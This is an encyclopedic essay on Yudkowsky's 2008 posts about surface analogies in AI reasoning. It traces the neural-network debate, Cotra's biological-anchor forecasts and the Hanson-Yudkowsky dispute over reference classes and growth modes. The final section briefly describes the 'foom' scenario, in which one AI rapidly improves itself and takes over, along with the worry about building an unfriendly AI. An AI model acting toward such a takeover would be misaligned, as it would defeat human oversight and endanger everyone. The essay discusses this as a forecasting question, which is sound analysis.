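# Yudkowsky's "Failure By Analogy": Surface Analogies in Reasoning About AI

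## What the two posts argue

*Failure By Analogy* is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on 18 November 2008. He published a companion post, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, about four hours later. In both, Yudkowsky criticizes the habit of expecting a new thing to do what a familiar thing does because the two are similar. His main example is the artificial neural network, which he thought had attracted hopes of machine intelligence because it looks a little like a brain.

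Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts appeared on the group blog Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum's entry on its successor, LessWrong, the blog opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as its main authors. PeerInfinity's wiki entry *Overcoming Bias* describes the blog as being about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. Yudkowsky wrote there daily from August 2007 and moved his posts to LessWrong, which he founded in March 2009.

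In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were starting a long public argument about the future of AI, which they later collected as a book. The book opens with a post that Hanson wrote six days before *Failure By Analogy*. Much of the argument was about how to forecast, and it used three terms that recur below. A forecaster takes the inside view when she reasons through the details of the case at hand. She takes the outside view when she sets those details aside and asks how similar past cases turned out. The past cases she picks are her reference class. For example, someone with Christmas shopping to do takes the inside view if he goes through his list and concludes that a free weekend will be enough. He takes the outside view if he considers that he bought the last present on Christmas Eve three years running.

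A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on data adjusts the strengths of the connections, so no programmer writes the rules the network ends up following. In 2008 such networks could read handwritten digits on cheques and do other narrow pattern-recognition tasks, but none could hold a conversation. The field had long been split between a camp that built systems modelled on neural nets and an older one that built systems to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In an introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), the AI researcher Patrick Winston described colleagues who hoped the neural-net systems would quickly overtake the symbolic ones. On 17 November 2008, the day before the two posts, Yudkowsky published "Logical or Connectionist AI?", in which he complained that outsiders thought those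 two camps were the only choices.

### The argument from causes

Yudkowsky had made the core of his case in June 2008, in "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes". He starts from the Law of Similarity, the magical principle that like things act on one another, so that pouring water on the ground should bring rain. He thought the principle had survived in AI, where someone builds a network, points out that it is parallel, interconnected and complicated like the brain, and waits for intelligence to appear. He objects on factual grounds that the units resemble biological neurons about as well as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too. He also objects on logical grounds that if X and Y share property A, and X also has property B, Y need not have B.

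He wanted a causal model instead, meaning an account of a thing's parts and how they interact, from which one can work out its behaviour. His example is a computer chip. Beads of solder on a circuit board look a bit like the beads of an abacus, and both devices add, but the chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors, if they work to specification, will carry it out. It would add just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. An engineer can trace the fault in a chip that gives 2 + 2 = 5, but there is no fault to trace in a network that fails to be intelligent if its likeness to a brain was the only reason to expect intelligence.

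*Failure By Analogy* turns this into a general form:

1. We want some property P.
2. X has P.
3. We build Y so that it resembles X in one or two visible ways.
4. We argue that Y, being like X, should have P as well.
5. Yet no reasoning about Y taken alone, as if X had never existed, shows that Y will have P.

Without the last line this would describe plenty of successful engineering. People copy things that work all the time, and often the copy works.

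One of Yudkowsky's examples of a surface analogy is an alchemist who coats a lump of lead with lemon glazing and expects gold, because both the glazing and gold are yellow. The example is vivid but proves little, since modern readers already know that a yellow colour doesn't make something gold. Early flying machines are a harder case, because wings do matter to flight. Their inventors imitated the flapping of birds' wings, which was the wrong feature to copy.

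Yudkowsky contrasts them with the Wright brothers, who calculated that their aeroplane would fly before it flew. He is "fairly confident" that birds did not appear in the final calculations. He argues that an aeroplane flies because it is an aeroplane, and would fly as high if no bird had ever existed.

Birds were a good deal more useful to the Wrights than they are in Yudkowsky's version. The Wrights got their method of control, twisting the wings to keep the craft level, from watching birds. They were also experimenters more than theorists. They tried the twisting on a kite and then on gliders, and they built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of small model wings. Yudkowsky's point about evidence still holds, because they trusted the machine on the basis of those trials and measurements, which anyone could have checked without looking at a bird.

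### Two tests for an argument

The first of the post's two tests asks how shocked a person could justifiably be if reality answered the argument with "So what?" Suppose astronomers have tracked the planets for centuries and confirmed general relativity to fourteen decimal places, and they predict where Mercury will be on 1 July 2009. If Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, they would have every right to be indignant. Now suppose someone says that house prices haven't fallen in twenty years and therefore won't fall next year. If prices then fall, Yudkowsky says, that person has no right to be shocked. (American readers in November 2008 were watching house prices fall.)

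Strictly, neither argument guarantees its conclusion. The astronomers also assume that the future will be like the past, but they have a theory of why Mercury moves as it does, which has survived precise checks and leaves very little room for a different outcome. So the test measures degrees of support, and on that reading it is consistent with the standard account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two things and infers a further similarity. It notes that such conclusions generally have more or less support and do not follow with certainty. Yudkowsky objects to people treating weak support as strong.

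The other test is whether a designer can explain the design to someone who has never seen X. Yudkowsky imagines an enthusiast who counts the synaptic transmissions per second in a human brain, gets 10^17 operations per second, and proposes to raise money for a computer that fast because intelligence is "bound to emerge" from it. A sceptic who claims never to have seen a brain asks why 10^17 is the right number, what "human-equivalent intelligence" is, and why computing power should have anything to do with it. The enthusiast can't answer without pointing at a human. The Wright brothers, asked similar questions, could explain that flying means a heavy object rises off the ground and moves through the air without support, and that their wings generate lift by pushing air downward as the craft moves forward.

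This is a severe test. One reader asked, under the June post, whether anybody then working on AI could pass it, and quite possibly nobody could. Another objected to the demand for a definition. This reader argued that nobody would talk about life if there were no living things, and that biologists work by comparing their descriptions with actual organisms, so AI researchers should be able to compare their networks with actual brains.

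Yudkowsky doesn't clearly separate two claims. The first is that a designer who can't explain the design without pointing at X has no good reason to expect success. The second, which he also makes in June, is that nobody will succeed in designing an artificial intelligence without being able to answer such questions. The first claim is hard to fault, provided the designer has no other evidence, such as a run of successful trials. The second is a prediction, and it doesn't follow from the first. The Montgolfier brothers thought that smoke, not heat, lifted their balloons, but they still succeeded because they could build, watch and try again. The next section discusses whether AI could also be built this way, without a correct explanation of why it works.

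### Where analogy works

Yudkowsky accepts that analogy can work, but says it is less likely to when the objects are more complex or less alike, the conditions for success are narrower, the machinery is more complicated, or the thing used as a model is less deeply understood. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably push another log across and try again, but nobody builds a toaster oven that way. The strongest case is two things with nearly identical insides, where one can almost prove results about one from the other. Two deterministic computations with the same data and the same rules must give the same output. He adds that if a single input bit is flipped, the outputs need not have anything in common.

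That condition already allows for one reader's objection that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain should think, just as a sufficiently faithful simulation of a bird would fly in a simulated sky. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that such a project would eventually succeed, but he doubted that it would come first.

Yudkowsky exempts mathematics almost entirely because mathematicians can check what their analogies suggest. If theorem B suggests a method for theorem A, a mathematician can prove A independently, whether or not B is true. Feedback comes quickly, so mathematicians learn which similarities tend to be useful. They can also always see everything inside the objects they compare, while an alchemist sees only the surface of the metal. Yudkowsky adds that although mathematicians and alchemists both use "analogies", the shared name doesn't make their practices alike, and the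 success of one is no evidence for the other.

Readers argued that if analogies are fine in mathematics because a proof comes afterwards, they should be fine wherever some check comes afterwards. One commenter called them great generators of guesses. Another said he would feel no shame in reasoning that birds flap, that flapping seems to have something to do with flight, and that flapping wings are therefore worth trying. Yudkowsky conceded most of this within hours. His second post says that flapping wings were worth trying once, so long as the inventor notices when they keep failing. The dispute is therefore about how much confidence an idea deserves before anyone has tested it, rather than where ideas come from, and the commenters mostly agreed with him about that.

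The first commenter under the post, apparently Hanson, asked whether the advice is just "prefer better analogies". The commenter argued that likeness comes in degrees. The more fundamental the features two things share, the more other features they will probably share, and it is foolish either to ignore analogies or to expect too much from them. Yudkowsky could reply with his second test, since even a better analogy still mentions X, while a causal model of Y does not. But that reply only helps someone who has a causal model. Where nobody has one, people must still decide what to expect, and they can do little except ask which features look fundamental. Hanson argued roughly this the next day in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy".

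Readers also argued in June over whether a shared property counts as evidence at all. One appealed to Ockham's razor, the rule that prefers simpler hypotheses. "X and Y both have A and B" is a shorter description than "both have A, X has B, and Y lacks B", so learning that they share A should raise the odds that they share B. Others objected that this would make any two yellow things identical. The reader answered them well with an example in which X has all of a hundred properties and Y certainly has the first. There are 2^99 possible combinations for Y's other properties, and only one matches X completely. That combination may well be more likely than any other single one, but it can still be very unlikely overall because the probabilities of all the others add up. A shared feature is therefore some evidence of further likeness, but usually far too little to justify a research programme.

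Another commenter argued that things that look alike often work alike because similar causes produced them, so likeness is a reasonable starting guess until one learns that the insides differ. In Yudkowsky's examples, everyone already knows that they differ, because we know what lead is and what solder is for. Hanson also said that a few failed analogies gave little reason to distrust analogy in general. His point is fair, because the examples show how an analogy can fail but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky had conceded in June that things alike in some ways are often alike in others, but he thought that by the time people can rely on the likeness, they generally know something about why it holds.

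Some readers doubted that anyone had ever thrown simulated neurons together and expected a mind. Yudkowsky named Artificial Development, a company that had talked that way in 2003 and had raised millions of dollars, and he said the attitude had been common in the 1980s. He narrowed his target a good deal by exempting researchers who knew what their training methods were and weren't good for, and neuroscientists who modelled real neurons to understand them.

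### When the analogy flatters

The second post opens by remarking that people do not instinctively recognise alchemy as stupid. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus studied something close to this in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*. They had people read a set of stories, then later gave them new ones that resembled the old in different ways. Surface likeness, such as similar characters, largely determined which old story people remembered. But when people rated how well a conclusion from one story would carry over to the other, they relied on shared causal structure. This suggests people can tell a weak analogy from a sound one better than Yudkowsky's remark implies, at least when they understand both sides. Alchemists didn't understand lead or gold, so they could judge only by surface likeness.

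Yudkowsky adds that the surface likeness need not be visible. He calls it "failure by affective analogy" ("affect" is the psychologist's word for good or bad feeling) when someone says a lot of nice things about X, notes that Y is similar to X, and expects nice things of Y. In this version of the lemon glazing example, the glazing is delicious as well as yellow, and its taste becomes a reason to expect great things of it in the Philosopher's Stone. Someone can also make Y look good by saying horrible things about Z and presenting Y as its opposite. Yudkowsky had heard people say that neural networks are decentralised, like democracies, or emergent, like capitalism.

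He then lists fourteen pairs of words that make up what he calls the standard revolutionary new AI paradigm, with a Dark Side and a Light Side borrowed from *Star Wars*. The Dark Side is top-down, centralised, serial, logical, deterministic and rigid, while the Light Side is bottom-up, distributed, parallel, fuzzy, stochastic and flexible. Several of these are ordinary technical terms. A serial program does one step at a time, and a stochastic one uses chance. By the end of the list, the contrast is between "Control and Uniformity" and "Freedom and Individuality", which has no engineering content, but a reader who agreed with "parallel" has already been led to side with freedom.

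Yudkowsky says that people who like an idea then accept further praise of it more easily, and the praise makes them like it more. He links this to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a thing with one good quality has others, and to the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a thing's merits by how one feels about it. Eventually the new idea seems certain to achieve something extremely difficult, such as general intelligence, although nobody can explain step by step how it would do so.

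Experimental evidence supports part of this chain. Yudkowsky's *The Affect Heuristic* (2007) describes a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues in which subjects read arguments for and against an airport buying new safety equipment, then rated their support from 0 to 20. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives, the other that it would save 98% of 150 lives. The second option is slightly worse, since 98% of 150 is 147, but its mean support was 13.6, against 10.4 for the first. The proposed explanation is that 150 lives sounds vaguely good, while 98% of anything sounds excellent because it is so near the top of its scale.

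Readers of that post found other explanations. People normally assume that a speaker adds a detail for a reason, and "98%" can suggest a success rate that would hold again next time, which "150 lives" does not. If subjects heard it that way, their preference was not so foolish. Even on Slovic's reading, the study concerns one piece of equipment described in two ways. It suggests that an attractive word or number can raise people's opinion of a thing without the thing being any better. The subjects did not transfer a good feeling from one object to another because the two were alike, which is what makes affective analogy an analogy, and they weren't engineers with years in their field. Yudkowsky's evidence for the claim that pleasant words sold neural networks to AI researchers is his list and his own experience of the conversations.

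Yudkowsky cared most about the same mistake in what he then called Friendly AI, the problem of building an AI that reliably does good. He writes that some people seem to think it is enough to stamp the machine with Democracy and Love and Apple Pie and "paint an American Flag on the case". They name good values but can't explain how the machine would choose its actions or what inside it would make it behave well.

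His remedy begins with calibration, which means matching stated confidence to how often one is right. A person should say 90% only if their information is good enough to be right nine times in ten; if it is good enough for six, they should say 60%. He also warns against the opposite error. Futurists who had grown up with newspapers' false promises about AI now felt bad about the subject and predicted that AI was a century away. He argues that affect was again shaping their judgment, this time through negative feelings, and that bad predictions should be discarded rather than used as evidence.

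Yudkowsky then goes much further, writing that if he doesn't know his AI design will work, it won't. This is hard to reconcile with the advice about 60%, since a designer with a 60% chance of success doesn't know the design will work but will succeed more often than not. He does allow for caveats, among them that nobody can be sure a search will succeed before running it. The best case for the rule is probably that very few possible designs would work, so a hopeful guess nearly always fails. But he supports it by saying that "history suggests" it, because earlier AI projects relied on hope and disappointed. That is a forecast from a reference class, made in the same week that he and Hanson were beginning to argue about when to trust such forecasts.

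Yudkowsky sets an even stricter standard for friendliness. He says a designer should ask whether the evidence forces the belief that the AI will be friendly, because the AI could still turn out unfriendly if the evidence only allows that belief.

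## Neural networks and the brain: how the main example turned out

People who argue over whether Yudkowsky was right about neural networks often have different claims in mind. One is that a network's resemblance to the brain is not a good reason to expect intelligence from it. The other is that networks built without a theory of intelligence would not become intelligent. He stated the first explicitly and repeatedly, but mostly just implied the second.

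### What he wrote in 2008

In *Failure by Analogy* Yudkowsky wrote that a standard network resembles biology "around as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He meant a network that learns by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. He thought such a network shares only "the spiderwebby look" with real neurons, and he doubted that the look mattered. He suggested that brains may perform well because natural selection worked on their design for so long, and that neurons may simply be the material evolution had available. An ordinary processor might suit much of the work better.

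Yudkowsky was kinder to the mathematics of neural networks. "Logical or Connectionist AI?" traces the field from the perceptron of 1957, a one-layer network that could not even learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on. By his count, researchers took seventeen years to get from there to backpropagation, which he found obvious in hindsight. He granted that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems and thought it a deeper idea than anything in symbolic AI. He did not expect symbolic programs to produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He added that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but said this fact alone supported no conclusion.

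The systems he praised had builders who knew why their designs worked. One was a robot that learned to run in about a minute, controlled by some twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation taken from the study of animals. Another was the Bayesian network, a program that reasons about uncertain facts and whose correctness follows from the axioms of probability. He replied "I'm no fan of neurons" to a reader who assumed he believed in neural networks.

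He came closest to a forecast on 7 December 2008, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, later reposted it with a one-line moral: to make progress, you must truly understand what you are trying to make. In the original, an enthusiast praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that not knowing how your AI works is bad. He then lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence:

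1. Buy a computer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Load a machine with an enormous number of facts.
4. Copy a brain part by part.
5. Evolve an AI by simulated natural selection.

He said that the last two would work eventually, given enough time and resources, but did not say the same of the first. A reader of MinibearRex's repost objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces programs that beat the alternatives even though nobody understands them.

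A book chapter that Yudkowsky published in the same year suggests the opposite. It describes neural networks as a hopelessly opaque technique that had grown in power over decades. His nightmare was a field stuck with mature, powerful methods that combine into an unfriendly AI. He would hardly have worried about this if he had been sure that networks could never get that far. He probably thought success was unlikely, at least for a long while, but he never gave a probability or a date.

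### How much a resemblance is worth

A resemblance can be real evidence and still leave the conclusion very improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor has 10,000 designs for a thinking machine and only ten would work, so the prior odds on any one design are 1 to 999. Half of the designs that would work share a certain feature with the brain, and so do a tenth of those that would not. That makes five working designs with the feature and 999 failures with it. If she picks a design at random and finds that it has the feature, the odds that it works are five times higher than before, but the chance is still only 5 in 1,004, or about 0.5%.

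That five is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the feature is among successes divided by how common it is among failures. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If only one failure in 200 had the feature, the ratio would be 100. About 50 failures would then share the feature, and her chance would be 5 in 55, or about 9%, which is higher than the chance of success for plenty of research that gets funded.

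The argument about neural networks is over how large the ratio was, which depends largely on how one describes the shared feature. If the feature is "many simple connected units", the ratio is small, because earthworms have it and so did every network anyone had built by 2008. If it is "as many adjustable connections as a brain, trained on a comparable amount of experience", no failed system had it, because nobody could afford to build one. An enthusiast who meant the second had a much better argument than Yudkowsky's voodoo doll comparison suggests, although there was no way to test it in 2008.

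### Whether the forecast failed

As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems are very large neural networks, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that the AI company OpenAI released in October. The conjecture sets limits on how closely fast programs can approximate the best answers to many hard problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These systems were built without a finished theory of intelligence, so if Yudkowsky forecast in his posts that one would be needed, he was wrong.

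In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) cites the 2008 argument while disputing Yudkowsky's more recent doubts that current methods will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Pope writes that Yudkowsky explained there why he did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, then adds in parentheses that, more precisely, Yudkowsky explained why he rejected an argument based on the brain for expecting it. Much of the discussion under Pope's post is about the difference between these two descriptions.

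Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, took the harsher view there. He collected Yudkowsky's remarks on neural networks and asked readers whether each was more likely to come from someone who expected networks to work or from someone who didn't. This is the likelihood ratio again, and here it counts against Yudkowsky, because people who privately expect a technology to succeed seldom write about it like that. Turner also admitted that he had at first presented his interpretation as something Yudkowsky had explicitly said, and he edited his comment.

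Yudkowsky's defenders replied that his logical point had held up well. They argued that today's networks are intelligent because their developers trained them to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, a task that rewards competence in almost everything, and not because the networks look like brains. One defender remarked that training the network behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on chess instead would produce no general competence at all. The arrangement of the units also mattered. Networks that linked every unit in one layer to every unit in the next scaled badly, and researchers had to find better structures.

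All of this is true, and it supports the first claim, that the likeness was not enough. It does little to support the second, because researchers found the better structures and training tasks largely by trying things, much as the Montgolfiers got their balloons to rise. Another defender pointed out that people do not really design these networks. An automatic procedure adjusts the connections, and the data and computing it needs are hugely expensive, which fits Yudkowsky's view that building without understanding is hard. That is a reasonable point about expense, but companies turned out to be able to pay, and the 2008 posts give readers no reason to expect that.

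A third defence is that Yudkowsky may have expected networks to succeed but kept quiet because he thought them dangerous and didn't want to encourage anyone. This is possible, but nobody can check it. Critics in the thread wanted to know how far to trust his judgment now, and they could assess that only from what he had published.

### Was the argument from the brain sound all along?

Gwern Branwen, a writer who argued early on that networks would keep improving as they grew, defends Yudkowsky on some points but not on the analogy. Branwen says Yudkowsky never denied that networks could work. Yudkowsky's main objection, which Branwen thinks still stands, was that they were black boxes and very hard to make safe. In Branwen's account, Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did nearly everyone else in his circle. But Branwen says he took an interest in networks in those years because of a basic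 argument, which he calls "so obviously correct", that humans are neural nets and so neural nets must be able to produce general intelligence.

This argument needs no likelihood ratio. If the brain is a neural network, at least one neural network is intelligent, and the only questions left are whether people can find another and how long it will take. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that "neural network" covers two quite different things here, since artificial networks barely resemble biological ones. The argument then depends on whether the differences matter, which nobody knew in 2008. It was a sound enough case that intelligent artificial networks were possible to deserve more than mockery, but it didn't help predict when they would arrive. Branwen recalls that networks then seemed "a colossally long way away", and that even a researcher lavishly praising his own laboratory could cite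 little more than a win in a handwritten digit recognition contest.

One commenter, who had long favoured brain-like approaches, agreed that the brain was always an example of a big neural net that worked. The open question was how hard such a design would be to reach. For this commenter, the decisive evidence came between about 2010 and 2014. Researchers had assumed that training would often get stuck on a poor arrangement of connections that no small change could improve, but in large networks this mostly didn't happen. This is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky had asked for, because it is a fact about how artificial networks learn that anyone could have tested without mentioning a brain.

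Pope goes further and says that people who based their optimism about networks on the brain were right to do so. They were right about the outcome. Whether they had good grounds is harder to settle, because this is a single success, and even weak analogies occasionally lead to correct predictions. The brain was also a poor guide to the details of the machine, though a good one to its general kind. Branwen says that much of the neuroscience-inspired research at the AI company DeepMind is now forgotten. The transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies modern language models, owes even less to neuroscience than most of its rivals did.

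### What Yudkowsky has conceded

Yudkowsky made the concession most directly relevant to his 2008 views in September 2021, in written comments on a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He wrote that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier over the 2010s than in the picture he had argued for against Hanson. In the same round of conversations, he credited Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, with correctly making the bold prediction that deep learning would work at all.

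People more often cite his March 2023 appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. He said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had gone past the point he had expected the approach to reach. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. Transformers date from 2017, so he can't have held that opinion in 2008, at least in that form. He also didn't fully reverse his view. In a TED talk the same year, his "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity was still "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away.

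It is unclear when Yudkowsky changed his mind. Bouchard (2023) asked LessWrong readers in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* One reader guessed that it was after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program, beat a champion Go player in 2016, because someone at Yudkowsky's institute had said the match surprised him. Bouchard also recalled that, in a Facebook group some time between 2014 and 2017, Yudkowsky had supposedly said that neural networks were not the royal road to AGI and that he leaned towards symbolic AI. Bouchard repeated this in several later discussions, including the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the institute's appeal for donations.

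Bouchard's recollection should no longer count as evidence. In January 2026 Bouchard located the old Facebook comments, found that the recollection was wrong in important details, and added notices to warn readers that it is unreliable. The part about symbolic AI was always hard to reconcile with the remark about a computer the size of the moon. The case that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks is based on his published words, so it doesn't depend on the recollection.

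In the same comment thread, Bouchard quoted a review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and, to his credit, had admitted the mistake. Duncan Sabien, who works at the institute, defended Yudkowsky, replying that he had always offered such opinions as guesses. Sabien said that some had been wrong, but that none had been central to Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI of any design would be very hard to make safe. Another reader thought it was still reasonable to hold the guesses against him, since arguments about future machines depend on predicting what the machines will be like.

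### Estimates from the brain's computing power

The enthusiast in *Failure by Analogy* who wanted a computer capable of 10^17 operations per second was reasoning from the brain in a second way, by trying to match its amount of computation. Later estimates of this kind were much more sophisticated. The best known is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra wanted to know when it would become affordable to train a "transformative" AI, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used biology to set a range for how much computing the training might take, without claiming that intelligence would emerge from a big enough machine, and then projected falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms.

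Cotra's reference points, or anchors, are very far apart. She took the brain to perform about 10^15 operations per second. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 32, so the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain does while growing up, is about 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor, the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, is about 10^41 operations. She gave the lifetime anchor 5% of her weight and the evolution anchor 10%. She gave most of the rest to three estimates in between, based on how much data a network would need if it used about as much computation as a brain. The resulting median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

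Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation required depends on the algorithm, and he expected algorithms to change a great deal in the three decades that Cotra's median allowed. He added that if neural networks much like those of 2021 did turn out to be enough, it would be because AGI had come far sooner than she forecast. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar calculation in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

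Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The enthusiast's machine would perform 10^26 operations in those same 32 years.

The coincidence doesn't show much. Using Cotra's figure for the brain makes the answer a hundred times smaller, and a companion study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith put the plausible range for the brain's speed at 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, which is wide enough to make a match easy to get. The models were also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their training is not much like a person's.

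The large anchors fare worse in this comparison. The 2026 models used about a million-billionth of the computation in the evolution anchor. They don't refute that anchor, because they haven't yet transformed the world in Cotra's sense, but systems that do days of skilled work make it look much too high. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate the actual gain at about sixfold a year. Over six years, the first rate cuts the requirement by a factor of four to eight and the second by a factor of more than 40,000. Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Yudkowsky was right that brains couldn't reveal how much algorithms would improve.

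His title is still too strong. Branwen says that Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, was the one person who got the prospects of deep learning broadly right. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because of projections of computing power much like Moravec's and partly because of an enthusiasm for neuroscience that turned out to be misplaced. Legg's date looks at most a few years early, while Moravec's was off by well over a decade. That is a lot of error for one method, but the people who dismissed such calculations in 2008 and thought neural networks were hopelessly far off did worse than Legg.

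## The dispute with Robin Hanson over reference classes, 2005 to 2010

Yudkowsky was arguing against forecasts based on similarity years before he wrote about alchemists and neural networks, and his main opponent was Robin Hanson. Their debate of late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was about "foom", in which one AI system rapidly gains overwhelming power by improving itself. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI at under 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Hanson traced much of this gap to a disagreement about method that had already lasted three years.

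### Where both men trusted past cases

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson disputed the experiments behind the outside view. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* describes studies by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues on how badly people predict when they will finish things. One group planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group simply said when they expected to finish, which was four days before Christmas on average. Both groups finished about three days before. In a separate study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

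In the shopping study, detailed planning made people more optimistic without making them faster. But nobody consulted a past record, and the people who made no plan were off by only a day in their predictions. The essay study is better evidence for the outside view, because the students already knew the figure they could have used to correct their predictions.

Yudkowsky told his readers to take the outside view of such tasks, and Hanson wanted to extend it to technology. In October 2005 Hanson started a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* on the extropy-chat mailing list. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations had taken.

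Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that nothing was similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated flips of the same coin. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who put a number on the date was "screwed".

Hanson proposed a reference class anyway: all the times someone had predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. Researchers could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson must have had a good idea of the answer when he chose the class. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No ready-made list of such predictions existed either, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited his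 thesis.

Hanson answered that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, whose paper had prompted the thread, set no such limit on the outside view. They had warned that people treat their problems as unique even when useful records exist. Hanson added that simple linear models often beat sophisticated human intuition, so even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

Hanson was right that people often say "my case is different" and then miss their deadline. But simple models became known for their accuracy on tasks like predicting students' grades, where researchers had the outcomes of many earlier cases. Nobody in the thread had comparable records for predictions of unprecedented events.

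### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had already built an outside view from the history of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, drafted in 1998 and revised in 2000, he found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, each with its own doubling time, fitted 54 estimates of world output over two million years well. He called these periods modes. He included the earlier growth of animal brains as a reference point, though he granted that it isn't obviously growth in output.

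| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times | 5 weeks |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times | 3 weeks |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times | 14 weeks |

The last column shows the present doubling time of 15 years divided by each past speed-up. For example, the economy doubled about 267 times as fast under farming as it had under hunting, and 15 years divided by 267 is about three weeks.

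Hanson's own figures differ, partly because his first model has an extra growth mode, in which the economy doubles every 58 years. This mode dominates from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson could find no natural interpretation of it. If it counts, the jump from farming to industry becomes two smaller jumps, and Hanson's forecasts for the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The forecast from the same history can therefore be fourteen weeks or several years, depending on whether one counts the industrial revolution once or twice.

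Hanson preferred a second model, in which one growth mode blends gradually into the next. In this model, the industrial mode doubles the economy every 6.3 years, but the economy of 2000 was only part of the way into that mode. If the next jump in growth rate matched one of the three past jumps, the new doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

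It is less precise than it looks, because it rests on only three jumps, one of which compares brains with economies. Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and predicting output growth over the next century. Output grew 37-fold. The first model predicted 35-fold growth and the one he preferred predicted 22-fold, although the preferred model's estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed.

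In June 2008 Hanson presented the forecast to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article that uses "singularity" to mean a switch to a much faster growth mode. He wrote that growth might speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. Those numbers are inconsistent, because 15 years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Reaching roughly a week to a month requires starting from 6.3 years. Yudkowsky similarly mixed the two models in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he lists the first model's doubling times with the second model's forecast of one to two weeks.

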